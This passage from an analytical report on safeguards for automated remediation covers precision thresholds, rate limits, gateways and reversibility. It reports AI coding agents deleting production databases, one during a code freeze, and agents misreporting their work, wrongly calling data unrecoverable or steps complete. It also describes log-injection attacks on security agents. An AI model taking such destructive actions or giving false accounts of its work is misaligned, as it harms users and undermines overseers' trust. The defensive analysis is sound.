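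The rule evaluates each firing separately. The worst-case impact covers the greatest damage that many wrong firings could do together.

### Blocking, disabling and isolating

*Autonomic Security* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that security teams should let software act far more often. According to the post, products that blocked suspicious traffic began to replace products that only raised alerts in the mid-2000s, and customers tolerated false positives better in the products that blocked. A wrongful block was disruptive but easy to fix by restoring access, whereas a false alert wasted an analyst's time while an attack might still be running.

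This is often right for a single outside address, and the break-even figure of 5% reflects it. But the post has no data on what customers tolerated, and its comparison is uneven. The attack that "may still be running" is a consequence of missing a real attack, whereas a false positive involves no attack. A fair comparison would weigh the harm of wrongful blocks against the harm of the attacks that blocking stops, accounting for how often each occurs.

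The post also provides its own counterexample. Disabling a service account, which programs use to log in to each other, is easy to undo, but "What isn't reversible is payroll failing at 2am". The post proposes letting software act on everything outside a protected list and giving the owners of important systems a deadline for adding theirs. If the finance department forgets to register the account, the post does not count the failed payroll as a security failure. A safety case still has to count the harm to the unpaid employees. The harm from a wrongful block also depends on how quickly someone lifts it. The post acknowledges that this can take days when the request goes through the ordinary support queue.

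*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, an online template for security teams, sets stricter conditions for automated actions that could do more harm. The software can block an address on any one of three findings, such as several internal machines contacting it in a suspicious pattern. To isolate a machine, it needs a high-confidence alert and confirmation from a threat intelligence service, and an analyst must approve isolating a production machine. To disable an account, it needs several alerts and activity that is unusual for the user. Disabling an administrator's account also requires approval, and the template excludes critical service accounts.

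The order broadly follows the decision rule, but the template contains no error rates. Its pieces of evidence against a user may also be less independent than they look. The examples include "impossible travel" (logins from two distant places within a short time) and a successful login from an unusual location after several failures. An employee who mistypes a password while using a new VPN that makes their laptop appear to be in another country could trigger both signals, and would also depart from the usual pattern.

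At their semi-autonomous level, Mohsin and colleagues similarly let software block known malicious addresses on its own but require confirmation before it isolates critical servers. They calculate autonomy as *A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*), where *C* is complexity, *R* is risk, *T* is trust, and the two λs are weights. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. If both weights are one half and trust is 0.9, a task of maximum complexity and risk gets an autonomy of 0.9, which is in the paper's range for full autonomy. High trust can therefore outweigh almost any risk. Under the decision rule, a precision of 90% would still be too low for software to isolate the production machine in the table.

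Microsoft applies a single high threshold instead. Defender's automatic attack disruption feature disables accounts and isolates devices during an attack without waiting for approval. In its documentation, Microsoft defines confidence as the detector's precision and reports 99% or higher in production. It tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually. At 99%, isolation is worthwhile unless a wrong isolation does more than 99 times the harm of waiting during a real attack, which is rare for an ordinary office computer. But precision can be much lower at one customer than the average across many, for example at a factory whose unusual maintenance software resembles an attacker's tools.

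Microsoft supports its argument for speed by describing an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender isolated the affected computer 128 seconds after the first detection, before the malicious program could fetch its next part. Microsoft stresses that two independent detection engines fired within the same second. But both reacted to suspicious activity on the same machine, so an odd but legitimate script might have set off both. The case is good evidence that a fast response can stop an attack, but it gives no evidence of how often the feature isolates the wrong machine.

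Microsoft has been much more careful with important machines. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, a Microsoft manager named Tamir explains that isolating machines over a false ransomware detection would significantly disrupt operations, and the article reports that key systems were excluded from isolation for this reason. The newer isolation feature is aimed at workstations, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set time.

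Microsoft has since found a way to contain attacks on some critical servers without fully isolating them. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community site, describes restricting only the network functions an attacker is using. The method covers domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network, and the servers that translate names into addresses or assign addresses to devices.

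Partial containment would also suit a hospital. A hypothetical computer might collect the readings of every patient monitor on a ward. If software wrongly isolates it, nurses have to watch each bed in person until someone restores the connection. If the software fails to isolate it when it is infected, the infection may spread to other wards. Both harms are serious and hard to express as hours of lost work, so a break-even precision would be largely guesswork. The hospital can still reduce *W* directly by letting the software cut every connection except those to the monitors.

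### Triggers that an attacker can set off

A false positive rate measured from past records reflects accidental errors, but an attacker who knows what triggers the system can cause false positives on purpose and choose the target. If forged log entries make a healthy server look infected, the defenders' software takes it offline, and the attacker has caused an outage without breaking into that server.

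*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, security workshop paper, February 2026) describes Agent-Lock, a design that tries to contain this risk for language-model agents that respond to attacks in a security operations centre (SOC). Agent-Lock treats the agent as untrusted and lets it only propose actions. It first removes or neutralises text in the logs that resembles an instruction, and labels each field with its source. The agent then submits an action in a fixed format with its target and evidence, and a rule engine allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

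The engine rejects high-impact actions whose evidence comes from a source with a low trust score. The field in which a browser identifies itself to a website has a low score because any visitor can write anything there. Other rules apply to sequences of actions. They limit the number of disruptive actions in a given period, keep monitoring and login services reachable, and call in a person after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute.

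Addington also proves that no action Agent-Lock executes can disrupt "Tier 0", the most critical machines, such as domain controllers, provided that an attacker manipulates at most one log record per decision. The guarantee holds because the engine looks up the target in a register of machines and refuses every disruptive action against Tier 0, whatever the logs contain. The limit of one record therefore seems unnecessary for this result.

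The other assumptions are more important. The register must label every Tier 0 machine correctly, the attacker must be unable to edit the register or the engine, and allowed actions must have no side effects beyond those in the model. The last assumption excludes many realistic outages, since isolating an ordinary server can bring down a critical one that depends on it. The rules on reachability should catch some of these cases, but the experiments did not test them. The sample code also protects Tier 0 only from shutdown and isolation, whereas the theorem covers revoked users and changed access rules as well.

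A guarantee against wrong action can also protect an attacker. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the register as Tier 0, so it would refuse to isolate a laptop that an intruder had plugged into the network. Microsoft chose the opposite default, according to AvivSharon, who describes automatic containment of malicious addresses that belong to undiscovered devices. When Agent-Lock blocks an action, its published algorithm returns an error to the agent and logs the decision, but it does not call a person, which the team would need if the domain controller really were compromised.

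Addington tested the checks on single actions with 50 synthetic incidents, each run five times. GPT-4 without guardrails took a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of the harmless cases and 22% of the adversarial ones. With Agent-Lock, both figures fell to zero, while the success rate on real threats fell from 98% to 94%. Only five of the incidents used forged logs to incriminate the defenders' own machines, so there is limited evidence on that attack. When Addington switched off the check on sources, eight of ten attempts to plant instructions in the logs succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of only 22% for an agent with no protection, and Addington does not explain the discrepancy.

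The experiment nevertheless supports the rule that a second check should rely on a source the attacker cannot write to, since two log entries from the same compromised machine are no more reliable than one.

### Observed and true precision

To calculate precision, someone has to decide which firings were warranted, and that judgement can be wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish between observed precision, which appears to mean the score against imperfect labels, and true precision, the score against correct ones. They call the problem an "accuracy gap". Google sorts its evaluation data into three grades. Human experts verify the gold labels. Programs generate the silver labels, which Google calibrates against gold data and requires to meet a minimum quality. Programs also generate the bronze labels, using rules of thumb.

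Random labelling errors make a good system look worse than it is. But if the labelling program relies on the same signals as the repair agent, it tends to approve the agent's mistakes. If an agent is right in 90% of cases and the program marks half of its errors as correct, its observed precision is 95%. Microsoft's figure of 99% may have a similar weakness, because the company classifies its detections partly through expert review and partly through machine learning and correlation between its own products.

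Expert review of a sample can correct the estimate. Google selects incidents for review by stratified sampling, drawing separately from different groups so that rare kinds are included. The paper does not include the calculation, but a simple version would work as follows. Suppose the automatic labels approve 950 of 1,000 repairs and reject 50. Experts sample each group and find that 6% of the approved repairs were wrong and 20% of the rejected ones were right. The estimate of true precision is (950 × 0.94 + 50 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000, or about 90%. The number of cases experts need to review depends on the error rate the owners want to establish before they stop requiring approval.

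Google counts a repair as correct only if it matches the gold label exactly, for instance in the program and version to roll back. Google collects these labels when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The system suggests which repairs were applied, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves effort, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it, which adds an error to the labels that Google uses to correct all the others.

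Acting on a false positive can also hide it. If the software restarts a server that was only busy, the server comes back healthy and the log records a successful repair. Similarly, an isolated computer shows no further attacks whether or not it was infected. The observe stage avoids this problem because the software takes no action. If the server starts responding again by itself a minute later, the detection was a false positive.

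### The entry for the restart example

The owners would measure precision during the observe stage by having an engineer check each firing against the console log and the server's later behaviour. They would record the false positive rate per server per day. A rate per health check would look misleadingly small, because five servers with a check every ten seconds produce 43,200 checks a day.

Suppose a restart takes three minutes and an engineer needs an hour to bring back a hung server. The hard stops ensure that the other four servers are working, so a wrong restart leaves the cluster with one spare server instead of two for three minutes. A correct restart reduces the time with only one spare by 57 minutes. The break-even precision is 3 ÷ (3 + 57), or 5%, so even a trigger that is wrong five times out of six would be acceptable on these figures.

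The owners should still ask why the server was busy. If traffic is unusually heavy, a restart cuts off the requests in progress and moves the load to the other four servers, which makes the next false positive more likely.

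## Worst-case impact

The break-even rule compares the harms of a single action, so it doesn't account for software making the same mistake a thousand times in a minute. "Impact" can mean any of three quantities. The expected harm of one action is its average harm over the situations in which it runs. The worst harm of one action is the harm it does in the least favourable situation the limits allow. The worst harm of the automation is the harm it does if it repeats the action or carries it out everywhere at once.

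In the restart example, a wrong restart usually leaves the cluster with one fewer spare server for three minutes. The worst single restart happens when two other servers are already down and the monitoring has not detected this. The cluster then goes from three working servers to two, and stops until one comes back.

The automation does the most harm when its mistakes coincide. Suppose a company has 200 such clusters and the software wrongly restarts each of the 1,000 servers once a year. If the mistakes are independent, they almost never overlap, and the company will probably not lose a single cluster. If a faulty update breaks the monitoring and the mistakes all happen in the same minute, all 200 clusters stop. The number of wrong restarts is the same in both cases, but the harm differs because a cluster survives the loss of two servers and fails at the third. The owners therefore cannot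 find the total harm by multiplying the number of restarts by the average harm of each, which records from a quiet year would put close to zero.

The approval step limits this third kind of harm. An engineer who needs 30 seconds to approve a restart would take more than eight hours to approve 1,000 of them, and would surely become suspicious long before the end. The engineer adds less protection for a single restart, since they often look at the same readings as the software. Removing the approval step removes both the delay and the chance that an engineer will notice a suspicious number of restarts. Reddit's autoscaler removed many healthy servers in 16 seconds, too fast for anyone to have approved them one by one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues likewise warn that an agent's mistakes can spread further and faster than an operator's. Owners who want to remove the approval step therefore need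 enforced limits on how often and how widely the action can run.

### Limits on targets and rates

The Internet-Draft *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* first limits the size of each repair. A repair must name exactly one resource, such as one interface or one routing session, and the software must reject a request aimed at "all peers". According to the draft, single-resource repairs do less damage, are easier to roll back, and have effects that the software can check one at a time. But a single resource can still be very important, such as the only link between two offices. Software can also work through many targets one by one, so the draft adds rate limits.

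| Limit in the Internet-Draft | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per hour, across all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs to one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Repairs to one target in 24 hours that the software cannot roll back | 1 | 2 |
| Retries for one anomaly before the software calls a person | 3 | 5 |

Operators may choose stricter values, and the draft advises them not to exceed the maximums, but it does not explain where the figures come from. Its rules for counting repairs are more useful. The software has to count them from the execution times in its permanent log, because a counter in memory would reset whenever the software restarted. If the software cannot read the log, it should act as if it has reached its limit.

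These limits apply to each agent separately, and an agent normally manages only the device it runs on. None of the draft's rate limits counts repairs across devices, so the agents in a network of 1,000 routers could together make 5,000 repairs in an hour at the default setting and 20,000 at the maximum. If a faulty update makes every agent misread the same counter, they can disrupt the whole network while each stays within its limits.

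The Naoru configuration in Mah's slides allows one reboot per service every 300 seconds. Reboots over SSH and reboots through the management hardware share this limit. If each kind had its own limit, Naoru could reboot two servers of the same service within five minutes. But the limit applies to each service separately, so a fault that affects 100 services could still cause 100 reboots in that time.

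A rate limit slows the damage but doesn't stop it. At one restart every five minutes, software can take down all five servers in a cluster in 20 minutes if none of them comes back. The delay helps only if someone knows there is a problem, as Google's quota incident showed. To stop the damage at a chosen point, the software also has to check how much working capacity is left.

### Google's gateway

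Google puts such checks in Actus, a control system that acts as a gateway between its repair agent and the infrastructure (Papapanagiotou et al.). The agent chooses from a filtered list of permitted tools and submits a request, and Actus fills in the missing parameters to produce a concrete plan. Before executing the plan, Actus checks that the action addresses an open incident and looks for other actions already in progress. It also performs a dry run, in which a tool works out what the request would change without changing anything.

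For some actions, the gateway also has to confirm that enough capacity will remain. The paper's example is draining a cell, which means directing traffic away from one group of machines. The remaining cells have to absorb that traffic, so draining a cell may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous when traffic in the region peaks. A fixed risk rating for this action would therefore be wrong for part of every day.

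Google requires a dry-run mode in every system its agents use. A dry run could reveal that a request meant for one server matches forty. It cannot predict effects that the tool does not model, such as the failure of a program that depends on the server. Its prediction also becomes outdated if another server fails before the real run.

Narrow permissions help where these checks fail. Google gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, when it needs them, rather than the standing access of the engineers who built it. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if nobody foresaw that it might try.

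The gateway applies the same capacity checks and global rate limits no matter who makes the request. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that no infrastructure tool can take down production by itself, whether an agent or a person is using it. In the restart example, an engineer might restart one server by hand while the software restarts another. If each has a separate allowance of one restart, both stay within the rules and the cluster loses two servers. Counting both restarts against a single shared limit prevents this.

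The shared limits can also block engineers. An engineer may have a good reason to restart three servers together, for instance when the cluster has already stopped, but the gateway would block the request. The team then needs an emergency route around the gateway that the software cannot use. Google's separate identities for agents and people make this possible, because its systems can reserve some actions for people. The paper does not report the values of the limits or how often the gateway has blocked a request, so it describes a sensible design but does not show how well it performs.

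### The restart example under Naoru's rules

Naoru may restart one server in a five-server ZooKeeper cluster every five minutes, and it checks that four of the five are available. Mah's slide does not specify whether the four include the server about to restart. Suppose they do, and that servers take more than ten minutes to come back. Suppose also that a monitoring fault causes Naoru to diagnose all five healthy servers as hung, while the availability count stays correct.

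| Minute | Servers working | Servers the check counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | The first restart goes ahead and leaves four |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | The second restart goes ahead and leaves three |
| 10, with a current reading | 3 | 3 | The software postpones the third restart |
| 10, with a stale reading | 3 | 4 | The third restart goes ahead, leaves two and stops the cluster |

The limit allows the software to use up both spare servers but prevents it from stopping the cluster by itself, unless the count the limit relies on is stale.

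The reading also has to be recent. In the example, a count of four at minute 10 must date from before the second restart, so it is at least five minutes old. The owners' trigger entry requires every reading to be less than 30 seconds old, which prevents this failure if the timestamp records when the monitoring took the reading. If the timestamp records when the gateway received the reading, an old count can look new.

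A fresh count can be wrong too. A server may answer health checks before it has rejoined the cluster, so the check counts four available servers when only three are doing work. Even when the count is correct, two copies of the gateway can both read four available servers at the same moment and each restart a different one, leaving two. To prevent this, the gateway has to check the count and reserve the restart in a single step, so that the second copy's check includes the first copy's reservation.

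If each server instead returns within three minutes, the availability check passes every time, and the software can keep restarting servers all day. It would carry out 288 restarts in 24 hours, and the cluster would be one server short 60% of the time. The trigger entry's limit of two restarts per server per day reduces this to ten restarts, with the cluster one server short for a total of half an hour.

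Under the trigger entry's stricter capacity rule, one slow server blocks every further restart, so the cluster keeps four servers. The company with 200 clusters still needs a limit on simultaneous restarts across all of them. Otherwise the software could restart one server in every cluster at once and send 200 servers' worth of traffic to the remaining servers.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

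A stale check caused the first part of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly made plans for which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans independently in separate zones, so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

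Each Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before it reached the record for DynamoDB's regional address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan everywhere and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every network address from the record.

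The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped any Enactor from applying another update, so engineers had to correct it by hand. They restored the DNS information two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. To prevent the deletion, the Enactor needed to repeat its check at the moment it wrote the record. A rate limit would not have helped, because a single deletion emptied the record.

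The outage continued because other automation reacted to its effects. A large backlog delayed the network settings of newly launched virtual servers, but a health-check system brought those servers into use before the settings arrived. Some checks on healthy equipment then alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept removing load-balancer nodes and servers from DNS and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service.

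Applications with too little remaining capacity suffered connection errors. At 9:36 a.m., engineers returned all the healthy load-balancer nodes to service by disabling automatic failover. The failed health checks had also led to the termination of servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, while AWS was having trouble launching replacements.

Redshift, a data warehouse service, had a similar problem. Its automation replaces servers whose credentials have expired. During the outage it started many replacements that it could not finish, leaving the affected databases unavailable. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 that morning, but AWS did not restore all of these databases until the early hours of 21 October. A check that a replacement server was available would have been as useful as any limit on the number of repairs.

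Afterwards, AWS announced two limits of the kind a worst-case entry needs. It is adding "velocity control" to its load balancers, which caps how much capacity each can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. In the system that distributes network settings, it will also slow incoming work based on the length of the queue. In the meantime, it has switched off the DNS automation worldwide.

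The velocity control lets a load balancer remove only part of its capacity, so when a zone really fails, the load balancer will keep sending some traffic to broken servers. To set the cap, AWS has to weigh that harm against the harm of removing healthy servers, and its account does not include the value it chose. The cap applies to each load balancer separately, so a fault that affects all of them could still remove a lot of capacity in total.

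### Two cases involving AI agents

An AI agent can cause an outage with one command. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed both the database and its backups. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane says the data has since been restored.

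Crane presented the incident as a warning to companies rushing to give agents access to real systems. He also wrote that PocketOS had created the access token for routine work on internet domains and had not known that the token could delete storage. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab reproduces the command and explains that Railway's systems had received a valid request, authenticated with a customer's token.

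Railway nevertheless added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. According to its explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, these deletions had taken effect immediately, while the same deletions on the website already had the delay. Google's rule about applying limits to every caller is meant to close this kind of gap.

Limiting the agent to one target and a low rate of actions would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent deleted one volume once. Even a limit of one irreversible action per day would have allowed it. When the worst harm from a single run is unacceptable, as it is here, the owners do not need to estimate the harm from repeated runs. The effective limit is to give the agent a token that cannot delete storage.

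The cause of an outage at Amazon in December 2025 is disputed. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The report describes a 13-hour outage of the features that AWS customers use to manage their costs. Amazon has since attributed the outage to a "user error" (Fortune, 2026).

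Amazon says the cause was similar to the misconfigured access controls that can affect any developer tool. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it calls the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

Another disagreement followed in March 2026 over a series of incidents that Amazon discussed at an operations meeting. Amazon said that only one involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". However, Fortune reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, the reference disappeared from the document before the meeting.

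Judging Kiro's reliability would require knowing which account of the incident is right. An engineer writing a worst-case entry can learn from Amazon's account alone, because the company accepts that the effects of a mistake spread too far. Limiting access or the reach of each change would have reduced the harm whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### When nobody can list every cause

A sceptic could object that the worst case of a complex system is unknowable. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) supports this view. Hochstein compares putting AI agents on call with automating a control system, since operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy, and he argues that agents are the most complex software people have built. If so, nobody can list everything such a controller might do. Even the much simpler DNS programs at AWS had a flaw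 that appeared only through what the company calls an unlikely interaction.

The objection is right about causes, but a limit can hold without a complete list of them. If the gateway refuses every restart that would leave fewer than three working servers, the limit holds whether the request came from a bug, a misread log or an attacker. Similarly, a rule that DynamoDB's DNS record must never be empty would have prevented the first failure at AWS without anyone having to foresee the race between the two Enactors, provided the rule covered deletions as well as updates.

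Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, build this idea into their definition of autonomy. They describe each level *k* by three sets:

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ^read, *T*ₖ^write, *G*ₖ)

The first set contains the tools the agent can use to read data, the second the tools it can use to make changes, and the third the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. An agent with the same tools but fewer gates is therefore at a different level. The survey also proposes a contract, its own synthesis, that gives each level an execution budget and independent checks. Nobody appears to have tested this contract as a whole. Across 185 sources, Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that make changes.

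An enforced limit holds only if every request passes through the gateway, the measurements are correct, and the gateway's own code works. These assumptions are few enough to test, unlike the reasoning of an agent. In a practice environment, the owners can request five restarts at once, supply an old availability count, make the log unreadable, or run two copies of the gateway against each other. If a third server goes down in any of these tests, the claimed limit is false.

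It is harder to show what a limit on actions means for the people who depend on the system. During the AWS outage, some Redshift customers in every region lost access for more than an hour because Redshift relied on a login service in Northern Virginia to look up user groups. A limit on restarts does not account for such dependencies. The cluster's owners can be fairly confident about how many servers will keep running, but to estimate the harm if the cluster stops, they must separately study the services that use it.

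For the restart example, the owners could write that the software restarts at most one server in the cluster at a time, never begins a restart while another server is down, and restarts each server at most twice a day. They might also allow it to work on only two of the company's 200 clusters at once. The worst harm they would then expect from the automation alone is two clusters each down to four working servers.

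They would add that this holds only while the count of working servers is correct and less than 30 seconds old, and while everyone who restarts a server uses the gateway. If two more servers in one of those clusters fail during a restart, the cluster stops. The owners should include that outage in the entry even though the software would have taken down only one of the three servers.

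## Reversal procedures

The limits in the worst-case entry cap how much the software can damage, but how long the damage lasts depends on the reversal procedure. A server restarted by mistake is usually back in three minutes, whereas data deleted by mistake stays missing until someone restores a copy, if one exists.

### Four grades of reversibility

Exact restoration returns the system to the state it was in before the action. Restoration with loss brings back a working system without some of its contents, such as the orders customers placed after the last backup. Compensation leaves the original action in place and repairs its effect with a new action, as when a shop refunds a payment it took by mistake. An action is irreversible if no later action can undo or repair its effect.

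| Action | Usual grade | What can change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | Exact restoration | Someone has changed the same setting since |
| Server restart | Restoration with loss | The server does not come back |
| Disabled account | Exact restoration of access | Work that failed while the account was off needs compensation |
| Deleted database | Restoration with loss, from a backup | Irreversible without a backup; exact while a delay holds the deletion |
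| Sent message | Compensation, through a correction | Irreversible if it disclosed a secret |

A restart is hard to grade because nobody can undo it. The server normally comes back by itself, but it loses the requests it was handling and the contents of its memory, which might have shown why it hung. If it does not come back, an engineer has to compensate by setting up a replacement.

Re-enabling an account takes one command and restores the same permissions. But if the disabled account ran payroll, staff will still be paid late, and someone may have to cover their bank charges. The owners should therefore grade each effect separately and give the action the worst grade among the effects that matter.

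The grade of a deletion can change with time. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay after the PocketOS incident, so a customer can reverse a deletion exactly within that period but needs a backup afterward. The grade can also depend on how the software deletes something. *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified post on a Google forum, describes a coding agent that deleted a user's personal folders from the command prompt, bypassing the Windows Recycle Bin, from which the user could have recovered them.

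Messages are the hardest actions to reverse. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, a blog post about AI agents that fail, that nobody can unread an email. A correction repairs most of the harm from a mistaken outage notice but none of the harm from a customer list sent to a stranger. If the software waits a minute before sending, an engineer can cancel either message in that time.

The Internet-Draft on AI-managed network devices sorts actions into only two grades, reversible and irreversible. Software that resets a BGP session can't bring back the old session, since the two routers start a new one. Read literally, the draft therefore treats a routine reset as irreversible, so the software may do it only for the most severe anomalies and, by default, at most once per session per day. The draft also requires the software, before any action, to save enough information to restore the target,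 which is impossible for the irreversible actions it permits elsewhere. With four grades, the owners could class the reset as restoration with loss and set a suitable limit.

### Capturing and restoring the earlier state

Suppose a link between two offices starts dropping packets, and software raises the link's routing cost from 10 to 1,000 so that traffic takes another path. Before making the change, the software has to read the current cost from the router and save it. It shouldn't rely on the central record of settings, which may be out of date, because restoring a wrong value would add a second fault.

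Under the Internet-Draft, the software must never act if the capture fails, and it calls a person instead. A router that cannot report its own settings may also have a worse problem than a bad link. A capture can appear to succeed but still be useless, for instance if it produces an empty file, so the software should read the saved copy back before relying on it.

Before changing the link's cost, the software records the change it is about to make. Vanlightly recommends this practice, called journaling, which databases and file systems already use. If the software crashes halfway through, an engineer can see from the journal which change to look for. Without the journal, the link might keep its new cost for months without anyone knowing why.

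The software then checks whether the action worked, and the draft requires new readings for this check. To avoid repeated alerts, the software normally waits at least 300 seconds before it raises the same anomaly again. The draft warns that if this pause also applied to the check, the software could record a success while the packet loss continued.

If the link has not improved, or anything has become worse, the software restores the old cost. The draft sets the rollback threshold at a warning rather than a critical fault, so that the rollback starts before damage builds up. Undoing a change that had no effect also makes sense, because it leaves the next engineer one less difference to understand.

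Finally, the software has to check that the rollback worked. A cost of 10 on the router confirms that the setting is back, but traffic may still be taking the wrong path. In the draft, the software calls a person right after the rollback, and that person would benefit from knowing whether it worked.

After a failed repair, Google's AI Operator instead starts another investigation and looks for a new repair, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. They list rollback only among the abilities of the highest autonomy level. If the first repair stays in place, the second acts on a system that has already changed, and someone may later have to undo both in the right order. Suppose one repair raises a router's cost setting from 10 to 100 and the next raises it to 1,000. Undoing the later repair first restores 100 and then 10. In the opposite order, the setting ends at 100 instead of the original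 10.

### Keeping the way back open

Restoring a router's old settings requires a working connection to the router, and software that changes the wrong access rule can cut off the connection engineers would use. The Internet-Draft therefore forbids any action on management interfaces, on the loopback interfaces whose addresses engineers often use to reach a router, and on anything else the operator lists.

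The draft's safety rules could still block a rollback. Suppose the new routing cost sends the software's alerts over a path that drops them. The draft disables all autonomous actions when the software can't notify anyone, and read literally, this includes the rollback that would restore the alerts. The hourly limit is similarly ambiguous. It covers any change the software makes in response to an anomaly, so the software might not be allowed to undo its fifth repair of the hour. Implementers should exempt rollbacks from both rules.

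It is safer for the router to reverse the change by default. NETCONF, the configuration protocol used in the draft, has an optional feature called confirmed commit, in which the router applies the new settings but returns to the old ones after a set time unless it receives a confirmation. If the change cuts the connection, the confirmation never arrives and the router restores the old settings.

Backups need the same independence. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the database and its backups. Engineers also need another way to log in, so that they can reconnect the server that checks passwords if the software isolates it.

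### Two data losses in July 2025

Two incidents with coding agents, a few days apart, show why recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage. The first involved Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs software from a user's instructions. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. The database held more than 1,200 records of executives and data on about 1,200 companies, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*.

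In posts on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the recovery, though from a backup, and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination.

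Replit's instructions already contained the correct answer. A passage quoted in The Stack explains that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and discards every later change, including changes to the database. A real freeze would have kept that loss small. A user could have believed the agent and given up on data that was still recoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, users can restore the development database together with the code, and the Core, Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans include scheduled backups. The grade of a deletion can therefore depend on the customer's plan.

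The second incident involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying it out, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new folder. Vanlightly, who read Gupta's account before Gupta deleted it, describes what followed. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It ran a move command for each file, found the old folder empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete.

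When Gupta asked the agent to reverse the operation, it could not find the files. In its final message, quoted by ITPro, the agent said they were in "an unknown location" and called the loss an "unacceptable, irreversible failure". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and records that attempts to reverse it failed.

The cause is still unclear. According to Gupta's explanation, relayed by Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, each move overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived. But he wrote the analysis with the help of AI and admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows command involved. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, one commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single one. Another pointed out that the surviving file should have appeared in the folder listing but did not.

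The agent's message also made two incompatible claims. Someone might still find files in an unknown location, whereas overwritten files are probably gone. The agent could not search outside the project folder, so it had no good basis for calling the loss irreversible. A copy of the folder made before the first command would have allowed recovery in either case.

Lemkin's agent was wrong about recovery, and Gupta's agent was wrong about whether its own commands had worked. Vanlightly concludes that the errors that lead an agent to cause damage also impair its attempts to repair the damage, and recommends backups and recovery mechanisms outside the agent. Two incidents can't establish how often agents misjudge recovery, but they are enough to show that owners should base an action's grade on a tested procedure and never on the agent's own assessment.

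### How many wrong actions pile up

The longer a software fault goes unnoticed, the more actions must be reversed. At five actions an hour, the default limit in the Internet-Draft, a fault noticed after two hours leaves ten wrong actions. If each takes 15 minutes to undo, one engineer needs another two and a half hours and finishes four and a half hours after the fault began.

Let *r* be the number of actions per hour, *d* the hours until someone notices, and *u* the hours needed to undo one action. The number of wrong actions is *r* × *d*, and undoing them one by one takes *r* × *d* × *u*. The time from the start of the fault to the last reversal is

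*d* + *r* × *d* × *u* = *d* × (1 + *r* × *u*).

Another useful measure is the total time that wrong actions remain in force. If the actions are evenly spread, each remains in force for an average of one hour before anyone notices the fault, and another 1.25 hours before the engineer reaches that action. Ten actions at 2.25 hours each make 22.5 hours. In general, the total is *r* × *d*² × (1 + *r* × *u*) ÷ 2.

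| Case | Wrong actions | Time to undo them | Start of fault to last reversal | Total time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five an hour, noticed after two hours, 15 minutes each to undo | 10 | 2 h 30 min | 4 h 30 min | 22.5 h |
| Half the rate | 5 | 1 h 15 min | 3 h 15 min | 8.1 h |
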